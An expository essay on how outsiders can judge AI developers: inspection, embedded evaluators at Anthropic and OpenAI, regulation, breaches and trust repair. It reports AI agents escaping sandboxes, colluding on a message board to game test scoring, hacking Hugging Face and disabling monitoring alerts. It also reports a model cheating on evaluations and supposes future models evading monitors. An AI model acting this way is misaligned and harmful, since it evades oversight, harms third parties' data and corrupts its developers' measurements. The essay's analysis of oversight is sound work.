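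The statement does not rank Anthropic against its rivals. It singles the company out on the grounds that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and profits from doing so. That is a reasonable basis for holding Anthropic to its word, but a developer that never promised to pause cannot be criticized for withdrawing that promise. If critics concentrate on changed promises, the easiest way to avoid criticism is to make none. Wang and colleagues' rule of scoring silence as zero is crude, but it removes the advantage of staying silent.

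## Outside inspection and whether it supports or replaces trust

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's tests, incidents and promises comes from the developer, so people who rely on this record already trust the developer to tell the truth.

### The circle in a developer's own record

Suppose a developer has a 20 percent chance of a serious safety incident in any year. An honest developer always reports an incident and a dishonest one never does. This year's report lists none. If t is the probability an outsider gave to the developer being honest before she read the report, the chance that an incident happened anyway is

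0.2(1 − t)/(0.8 + 0.2(1 − t))

This is about 2 percent for an outsider who starts out 90 percent confident that the developer is honest, and 11 percent for one who is 50 percent confident. It stays at 20 percent for one who is sure the developer is dishonest, so the report reassures people only to the extent that they already trust its author.

A developer's own report of a clean year cannot build trust in its honesty. Honest developers report a clean year 80 percent of the time and dishonest ones always do, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 and the report counts slightly against honesty. The ratio cannot rise above 1 while dishonest developers are free to write the same report.

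An inspector can provide evidence that the developer does not control, even without seeing everything. Suppose the developer has hidden 20 incidents in its logs and the inspector reads a random tenth of the logs. She has about a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of finding none, so a clean sample is about eight times as likely if there was nothing to find. If the developer hid only one incident, she will miss it 90 percent of the time, and a clean sample is only 1.1 times as likely if there was nothing to find. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting habitual concealment than one large secret. The inspector must also choose the sample herself from complete logs, because otherwise she is relying on the developer's word.

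### Does checking rule out trusting?

In *Trust as a Commodity* (1988), the economist Partha Dasgupta wrote that trust applies when people must act before they can monitor what others do. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo similarly describes trust as delegating a task without supervising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry makes the milder claim that, past some threshold, the more people monitor someone, the less they trust that person. On these accounts, inspection replaces trust. For example, a customer who counts her change isn't relying on the cashier's honesty, even if she thinks he is perfectly honest.

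Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that people place trust well when they inquire actively rather than accept things blindly. Her view fits the idea that trust concerns particular tasks. An employer who audits a new bookkeeper's petty cash and finds it in order has some reason to let her run the payroll alone. O'Neill also warned that heavy accountability systems can backfire by leading professionals to serve targets instead of the people who depend on them.

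A developer might let inspectors see all its safety evaluations but none of its plans, such as how soon it will use a model to build the next one. Dasgupta and Taddeo seem right about the evaluations, since outsiders would no longer have to trust the developer to report them accurately. But outsiders would still have to trust it about its plans.

The inspection may have done little to support trust in the developer. The developer knew that inspectors would see the evaluations, so even a dishonest company would have reported them correctly. It also decided what to keep private, and a company with an alarming plan would have good reason to hide it. The secrecy alone is little evidence of bad intent, because most honest companies also keep their plans from competitors.

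Accurate petty cash is better evidence that a bookkeeper can be trusted with the payroll if she did not know anyone would count it. Inspectors can look for similar evidence about a developer by comparing its public statements from before it let them in with its files from the same period. If the developer told the truth when it could have lied without being caught, outsiders have a reason to believe what it says about its plans.

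### Verifiable claims

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues urged developers to make verifiable claims, which others can test against evidence, and set out a programme for doing so. One such claim would be "no employee can read users' conversations without a logged approval".

Brundage and colleagues recommended ten mechanisms. The four institutional ones were outside audits, red-teaming, rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws, and sharing information about incidents. Three concerned software, including audit trails that record how a company built and tested a system. The other three concerned hardware, including precise measurement of the computing power a project uses and funding for academics to buy enough computing power to test companies' claims themselves.

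The largest developers publish safety frameworks, pay bounties and describe at least some of their incidents. Outside audits came more slowly. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that third-party assessments help to validate safety claims and foster trust, but the company usually had final approval over what the assessors published.

The evaluator METR (2026) was unusually open about the terms of its evaluation in its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

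The same evaluation also showed the limits of testing a finished model. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught the model's misconduct and shared the incidents. It added that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to evade the monitors, and that nobody could tell whether this had happened without deep access to the company's internal systems.

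Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) extends the argument to companies' internal use of models before release, where some of the worst dangers arise. Many of these dangers depend on procedures around the model, such as whether monitors cover every use of it. Models can also recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo concludes that evaluators have to work inside the company.

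### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and release a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers.

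These rules make lying riskier, which slightly reduces the circularity, but they do not require outside inspection. The penalties are also small. The law's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and seek access to the model's source code. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer cannot refuse these inspectors because their last report was unfavorable. But the Act does not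 cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is uncertain how far the Commission can examine developers' internal use of their models, where Apollo sees some of the worst dangers.

### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators, who have nearly the same access as employees, fill part of this gap, and companies admit them voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to do so, as did OpenAI's Sam Altman. Companies also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the accord among the company's reasons for going ahead.

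Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. It excludes architecture because evaluators also work with competitors and could leak it by accident, and because it seldom matters for judging risk. Anthropic can approve an exception when it does matter. The six work apart from the rest of METR.

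Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it has the final say on what belongs in them. In return, as Сизов reports, METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Anthropic places METR in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier see only the information needed for a narrow investigation and can publish only with the company's approval.

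METR had already reviewed Anthropic's reports under older terms. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had a full veto but did not use it. According to 春夏冬, the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that the company's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Examples in the private version of the report convinced them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of the public version would think.

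The first assessment with high access appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

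METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers, so readers cannot check the assessment's conclusions. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

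Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to show a House of Commons committee the unredacted report when it asked about the redactions. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

The access still allowed a comparison that no outsider could have made without it. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below 2, and that it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was not false, but it would have left readers too confident that the factor was below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic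 risk was low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It admits four organisations instead of one and gives each a particular question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice.
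- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, and is expected to test the company's monitoring.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.
- Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the agreements at OpenAI. The terms come from the accounts by 春夏冬 and Mowshowitz, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

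| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts |
| Limits on reports | Redactions in fixed categories | Redactions of confidential information; limits on using what employees say | Redactions of non-public information; nothing about internal-only models |
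| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether redactions were justified | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and the effect on its conclusions |

Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The programme's protocols also include disclosure periods, which can delay publication.

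Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees with criticisms of the company may well keep quiet as a result. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

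By 4 December, Apollo was warning that the limits on its access might keep it from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behavior, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

### What an outsider can infer

The most useful term of METR's arrangement with Anthropic is that the company cannot veto METR's report. If a company can block a report, a missing report could mean that the evaluators found something terrible or that they never finished. Without a veto, a long silence would be a reason for suspicion, and outsiders can take a published conclusion to be METR's own. METR's broad access also offers some reassurance, because staff who can look around may find problems that nobody thought to ask about, but outsiders still cannot weigh the evidence themselves.

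OpenAI's agreements are narrower, so less can be inferred from them. A favourable report from METR would be good evidence about one very large training run, but OpenAI could have had worse trouble in another. A favourable report from Transluce would cover only released models, even though its staff will also see at least one that OpenAI uses internally. A critical report from either would be informative, because a serious fault in one area matters even if the company did well elsewhere.

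The OpenAI programme does have two advantages. Four assessors with different methods are less likely to miss a problem than a single team, as long as their questions overlap enough for one to catch another's mistake. Transluce will also give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see details that the public will not.

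### Are the inspectors independent?

Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in a company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many METR staff would fail the test applied to accountants, who normally could not audit people they had lived with or dated. He also thinks METR has too few staff and points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will.

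METR is fairly independent financially. It took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Transluce is taking nothing from OpenAI beyond computing costs and equipment. The independence of other assessors is less clear. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Anthropic says a pooled fund or a government should pay in the long run, but neither source exists yet. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before admitting it as an assessor. Goodfire declined, which counts in its favour, but Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

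A field experiment in Gujarat, India, gives good reason to worry when companies pay their own inspectors. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. No AI developer has accepted an evaluator it did not choose, and OpenAI also approves the individual staff whom Transluce sends.

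Dependence on access may matter more than money, since an evaluator that loses access can no longer do its work. METR's best answer to this concern is its record of public criticism. In May, METR (2026) judged that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access. METR was able to criticize a report's reasoning without losing its place, but nobody yet knows what would happen if it recommended stopping a profitable launch.

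Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the placement of bank examiners inside the largest banks by regulators. A bank cannot send those examiners home, and they can require it to change its conduct. METR cannot require Anthropic to do so. Legal power also helps only if supervisors are willing to use it. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

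### Trusting the inspector

An outsider who accepts an inspector's verdict without seeing the evidence has moved her trust from the developer to the inspector. This can be an improvement, because the inspector gains less than the developer does from wrongly calling a system safe. How much it helps depends on how far she trusts the inspector.

Suppose that an independent inspector always clears a safe developer and mistakenly clears a dangerous one 10 percent of the time, and that a captured inspector clears everybody. If h is the probability that the inspector is independent, a favourable verdict has a likelihood ratio of

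1/(0.1h + (1 − h))

The ratio is 10 when h is 1, about 5 when h is 0.9, and only 1.8 when h is 0.5. Better tests soon stop helping, because even if an independent inspector never made a mistake, the ratio at h = 0.5 could not exceed 2. Beyond a certain point, evaluators therefore gain more credibility from funding with fewer conflicts of interest than from another month of access.

Unlike a favourable verdict, an unfavourable one is convincing even if the inspector's independence is doubtful, because in this example a captured inspector never gives one. METR's finding that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared therefore deserves more confidence than its agreement that the risk was low. The ties that Gyges describes are a reason to discount only the agreement.

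Using several inspectors raises the ratio if they are independent of each other and of the developer. Two favourable verdicts at h = 0.9 would then give a combined ratio of about 28. But METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the few organisations able to do this work know one another and use similar methods. If they would all miss the same problem, a second favourable verdict adds almost nothing to the first.

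## What a breach does to trust, and how trust is repaired

If an inspector discovers that a developer never ran a required safety test, outsiders should draw different conclusions about the developer depending on what happened, even though the model is equally untested in every case. A power cut may have stopped the test, the staff may not have known how to set it up, or the company may have skipped it to launch sooner. The company may even have published results for a test that never took place.

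### Kinds of breach

| What happened to the test | Kind of breach | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| A power cut stopped it, despite sensible precautions | Accident | Very little, unless it keeps happening |
| Staff did not know how to set it up | Incompetence | The developer's ability to do this kind of work |
| The company had promised to run it but skipped it to launch sooner | Broken promise | Its commitment when a promise becomes inconvenient |
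| The company published results it had made up | Deception | The honesty of its reports, including earlier ones |

An outsider who trusts a developer because of its good record assumes that it has not betrayed reliance so far and that its past conduct predicts its future conduct. Incompetence weakens that prediction, especially for tasks harder than those the developer has managed. A broken promise contradicts the assumption that it has not betrayed reliance. Deception does wider damage because outsiders know most of the record only from the developer. If an outsider relies on 20 clean test reports and finds an honest mistake in one, she still has the other 19, but if she finds that the developer invented one, she no longer knows how many of the others are genuine.

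The categories can overlap. Repeated accidents suggest incompetence, and a company that knows about a weakness and doesn't fix it has a commitment problem. A developer has an interest in describing a broken promise as an accident, so its first explanation should not settle the matter.

### How much one breach should count

A single breach can outweigh many good outcomes because untrustworthy developers also behave well most of the time. Suppose that a trustworthy developer behaves well in 99 percent of its decisions and an untrustworthy one in 95 percent. The likelihood ratios are then

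good outcome: 0.99/0.95 ≈ 1.04

breach: 0.01/0.05 = 0.2

One breach divides the odds that the developer is trustworthy by five, and it takes about 39 good outcomes to restore them.

But an outsider who knows the complete record should sometimes think better of a developer that has had a breach. If only one of its 100 independent decisions was bad, the odds that it is trustworthy rise by a factor of about 12, because an untrustworthy developer would probably have had about five breaches. For someone who knows only that there was at least one breach in 100 decisions, the odds should fall by about a third, because the chance of that is 63 percent for a trustworthy developer and 99 percent for an untrustworthy one. People who follow a company through news of its failures usually have only this partial information.

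A breach should count for little if a trustworthy developer would have been almost as likely to suffer it. If 4 percent of trustworthy developers and 5 percent of untrustworthy ones have a certain kind of accident each year, an accident lowers the odds by only a fifth. It also matters who revealed the failure. Say that the chance of a breach is again 1 percent for a trustworthy developer and 5 percent for an untrustworthy one, but that the trustworthy one would report it 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. If nobody else could have found out, the developer's own report has a likelihood ratio of

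(0.01 × 0.9)/(0.05 × 0.1) = 1.8

in its favour. Outsiders who punish every admission of failure therefore misread the evidence, and they teach developers to keep quiet.

### Experiments on broken trust

Knowledge at Wharton compares a friend who forgets to return a rented film with one who also lies about having returned it. Most people would be slower to lend the second friend anything. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tested this reaction with 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22.

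Each participant played seven rounds with what seemed to be the same partner. In each round, the participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The researchers scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Even when participants kept their money, they learned what the partner would have returned.

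Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants received a false message that their partner would return $12. Before the third round, some participants received a promise that the partner would always return $9, some an apology, some both and some neither. The table shows how much each message changed the share of people who passed their money on, in percentage points. The last column is a projection from the researchers' statistical model.

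| Message | Round 3 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, with no later message | 0 | −36 | −37 |
| Promise, with no earlier lies | +58 | +7 | 0 |
| Apology, with no earlier lies | +6 | +2 | +2 |

The lies made no difference in round 3, but they greatly slowed the later recovery. A promise restored trust quickly, though participants who had received no promise trusted the partner just as much after several rounds of good conduct. After a lie, a promise raised passing in round 3 by only about 7 points. The apology had no significant effect.

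Lying paid at first. Averaged over all the later messages, a partner who lied would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for one who kept the money without lying. Over the next four rounds, the liar would have earned $3.95 a round and the other partner $6.48, so by the third of these rounds the liar would have lost more by lying than he had gained.

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers, but seven rounds are limited evidence for that. The false messages were also promises that the partner broke, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of lying from the effect of breaking a promise. The messages also persuaded more people to pass their money on, so the deceived participants lost more of it, which may explain part of the lasting damage. But the design made recovery easier than it would be for an AI company,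 because participants saw the partner's good conduct whether or not they trusted him, while people outside a company see little of how it behaves after a scandal.

Apologies have worked better in some other studies. Schweitzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in which participants watched a job applicant respond to an accusation that she had filed an incorrect tax return. She won more trust by apologising than by denying the accusation when it was of incompetence, but a denial worked better when it was of dishonesty. Her apology included an assurance that the mistake would not happen again, so the promise may explain part of the effect. In *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust*, Tomlinson (2012) separated apologies from promises in another trust game and found that the effect of an apology depended on whether a promise came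 with it. In *Building and Rebuilding Trust with Promises and Apologies*, Schniter and Sheremeta (2012) let players write their own messages before an unexpected second game, and those who had broken promises tended to apologise and make better offers.

These experiments measure what restores trust, which may differ from what ought to restore it. A company accused of lying has a reason to deny the charge whether or not it is guilty, so its denial is weak evidence of innocence, even if most people believe it. A promise is also weak evidence until the company has had a chance to break it.

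A company also has more to repair than a person does, because it has to change procedures, incentives and habits that many people share. The management scholars Nicole Gillespie and Graham Dietz argued in 2009 that a company must both introduce controls that prevent a repetition and show that it has become trustworthy. In their account, it responds immediately, diagnoses what went wrong, makes reforms, and then evaluates whether they work. This is a theory rather than an experimental result, but it gives outsiders specific steps to look for, which are better evidence of repair than a well-written apology.

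### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Agents running on these models were supposed to be cut off from the internet and, in many cases, from each other. They got around the restrictions and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing material, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

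The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed only one or two agents were involved.

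OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's side of the story:

- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet.
- In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff fixed the immediate problem and testing resumed, but the people leading the response did not know how significant the message board was.
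- From 10 July, agents used stolen credentials and software flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July.
- On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. It told Hugging Face and the public two days later that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It temporarily stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also tightened its test environments and extended its monitoring. Staff should now pause any activity that triggers the most severe level of alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

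On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control, while failing to follow its own policies and missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. He also accuses it of obstructing his investigation. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants $2,500 for each violation, any profits OpenAI made from the alleged practices, and court orders to end those practices.

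Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Bonta still has to prove his allegations.

### Competence, commitment or candour

The evidence of incompetence is strong, and most of it comes from OpenAI itself. Someone at the company had seen the warning signs about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI also had a monitor for the models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company later found that the monitor's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

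Bonta and OpenAI disagree about how the company discovered its loss of control. Bonta writes that OpenAI itself claimed to have found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI credits its own alert. Either way, the agents had by then been on the internet without permission for more than a week.

Whether commitment failed too depends on why the monitoring was missing. If nobody thought to extend it to these tests, that was another failure of competence. If people who understood the danger decided that monitoring would cost too much or slow them down, OpenAI put speed ahead of safety, as Bonta alleges. OpenAI's explanation describes the gap in monitoring but not why it existed. Halting training afterwards was costly, but it is limited evidence of commitment because, like the pause in September, it came after an escape.

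OpenAI's record on candour is mixed. It took responsibility two days after its alert and later published a long report with many embarrassing details. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so staying silent would have been risky. OpenAI also let outsiders investigate, but two METR staff and one Redwood researcher had only six days on its premises in total. By agreement, they did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its own inquiry was sound, so their findings are good evidence about the agents but much weaker evidence about the company.

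The undisclosed incidents may matter most. If Xinhua's figures are right, there were about three times as many losses of control as the public list showed. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and publishing details of some might have helped attackers, but OpenAI could still have published the total. Leaving incidents out is deceptive only if the company led people to believe that the list was complete, and the figures alone do not show that it did.

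In terms of Gillespie and Dietz's stages, OpenAI has responded, offered a diagnosis and announced reforms, but outside evaluation of those reforms has barely begun. Boone reports that in early October the company also disclosed that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure revealed a weakness in the company's controls, but it also showed that the company was checking them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that developers log all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations.

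### When other companies fail in the same way

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some basis. According to The Decoder, METR pointed to similar incidents at Anthropic and had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by its models in October. If every leading developer has had agents escape their limits, an escape does little to distinguish OpenAI from its rivals.

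This is a poor defence of the industry, however. Either such incidents would happen even to a trustworthy developer using today's methods, or no leading developer can yet be trusted to contain its agents. Either way, a customer who moves from OpenAI to a competitor has little reason to expect better containment, though she may find better monitoring or more honest reporting.

Research on other industries suggests that a failure at one company can hurt its competitors. Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues found that Volkswagen's 2015 scandal over cheating on emissions tests reduced the American sales of other German carmakers. Sales are an indirect measure of trust, and a similar effect among AI developers is plausible but not established. Losing trust in other developers would be reasonable if they share the cause of the failure, such as a training method that rewards models for high scores regardless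 of how they get them. One company's lie is much weaker evidence about another's honesty.

Blaming everyone equally also weakens the incentive to be careful. A company that invests in better containment gains little if customers judge the whole industry by its worst member.

### What surveys measure

Other surveys, like the Quinnipiac poll, have found low trust in the people who run AI companies. In a November 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 33 percent of US adults had confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests (Ludwig, 2026, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*). This was lower than for any other group Pew asked about. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most American voters do not trust AI company leaders to decide in society's best interests. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's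 trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that people trust AI's makers even less than AI itself.

AI experts trust AI companies only slightly more than the public does. In an April 2025 Pew report comparing 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts, 59 percent of the public and 55 percent of the experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Ignorance of the technology is therefore unlikely to explain most of the public's distrust.

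The questions differ too much to combine the results into a trend. Pew's November survey asked about all technology leaders, while Quinnipiac asked only about the leaders of AI companies. Answers also depend on the options offered. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys about AI itself. In Pew's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, but 37 percent chose the middle answer. A survey without a middle answer would have made many of those people choose a side.

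Opinion can also change independently of developers' conduct. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46 percent of Americans viewed AI favourably in early October, up from 42 percent a month earlier, while the unfavourable share fell from 51 to 45 percent. This shift came within weeks of the reports on the break-in, though some of it may be sampling error. The question was about AI and not its developers, but the result is a reason not to treat popularity as a measure of how well developers behave.

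Few of these questions specify what people are trusting developers to do. Someone who trusts OpenAI to keep ChatGPT running but not to contain its experimental agents has to give one answer for both. The answers can still help predict how the public will react to a developer's proposals.

### The September call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that AI development should slow down enough to ensure adequate safety and oversight. The agreement, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* calls unusual, quickly met with distrust.

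*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes the reaction to proposals by Anthropic's Amodei. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere but noted that the proposals would also be good for his business. The White House adviser David Sacks had repeatedly dismissed such proposals as attempts to capture the regulators, and critics warned that a slowdown could freeze the leading companies' advantage. Anthropic was about to file for a share sale that would value it at about $2 trillion. Critics also distrusted the proposed evaluators because of their ties to the AI companies. Olson expected the distrust to delay any effective response.

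The critics were right not to treat the call as proof of good character. A selfish company with a lead would also want its competitors to slow down, so the call is very weak evidence of good motives. But Amodei's motives have no bearing on whether the danger was real. Hugging Face had found the intruders in its own systems.

If a slowdown was justified, distrust was costly because it left the companies racing with inadequate oversight. If it was not, distrust protected customers and smaller competitors from an agreement that would have served the largest companies. Suppose that rejecting a justified slowdown does ten times as much harm as accepting an unjustified one, and let p be the probability that it is justified. Accepting it is better when

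10p > 1 − p

which is true for any p above 1/11, or about 9 percent. Someone who strongly doubts the companies could therefore still support a slowdown. The critics could reply that a permanent concentration of power would be just as harmful as the danger the companies warn about. With equal harms, p would have to exceed 50 percent.

Distrust does less harm when it leads people to change a proposal's terms instead of rejecting it. In the Council's article, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, welcomes the companies' voluntary steps but does not think they are enough. He wants developers to disclose what they pay evaluators and to make those payments through an independent nonprofit. He also wants Congress to authorise a self-regulatory organisation that could set and enforce safety standards. People could support a slowdown on those terms without trusting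 the companies that asked for it, though they would have to trust the new organisation.

Distrust that never responds to evidence also removes a developer's reputational incentive to behave well. If outsiders will distrust the developer whatever it does, it has no trust to lose by misbehaving.

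## Where trusting a developer differs from trusting a person or an established institution

A friend's past favours are a good reason to trust her partly because she and the favours will be much the same next year. If she lets people down, they can recover and stop asking. These conditions hold less well for hospitals and airlines, but laws, professional rules and decades of experience compensate for much of this. The conditions hold even less well for AI developers, which have only some of these safeguards.

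### Can people trust a company?

The security technologist Bruce Schneier thinks it is a mistake to trust a company as one would trust a friend. His *AI and Trust* (2025) distinguishes interpersonal trust, which depends on what someone is like as a person, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably. Morals and concern for reputation support interpersonal trust, while laws and security technologies support social trust. Someone can rely on a friend's character to get a parcel across town, but a worldwide delivery service requires trust in a system.

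Schneier says that because people use the word "trust" for both friends and companies, they mistake companies for friends when they are really services, and companies profit from the confusion. He expects AI to make this worse, since a chatbot talks like a person and may know a great deal about its user. It could be a "double agent" that appears to work for the user while serving its owner. He regards companies as "precisely as immoral as they can get away with" and argues that only government can make them trustworthy.

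Schneier's social trust is mostly what philosophers call reliance, because a person can have it without caring about the other party's motives. He is right that it depends heavily on laws, but reputation matters outside personal relationships too. His own example of social trust is Uber, where drivers and passengers behave well partly to protect their star ratings. Alfano and Huijts, in *Trust in Institutions and Governance*, treat reputation as one of the few sources of trust that work for both friends and large institutions. Friends also build trust by laughing together, suffering together and sharing an identity, which a company cannot do with the public. The public therefore has to rely much more on a company's record than a person does on a friend's.

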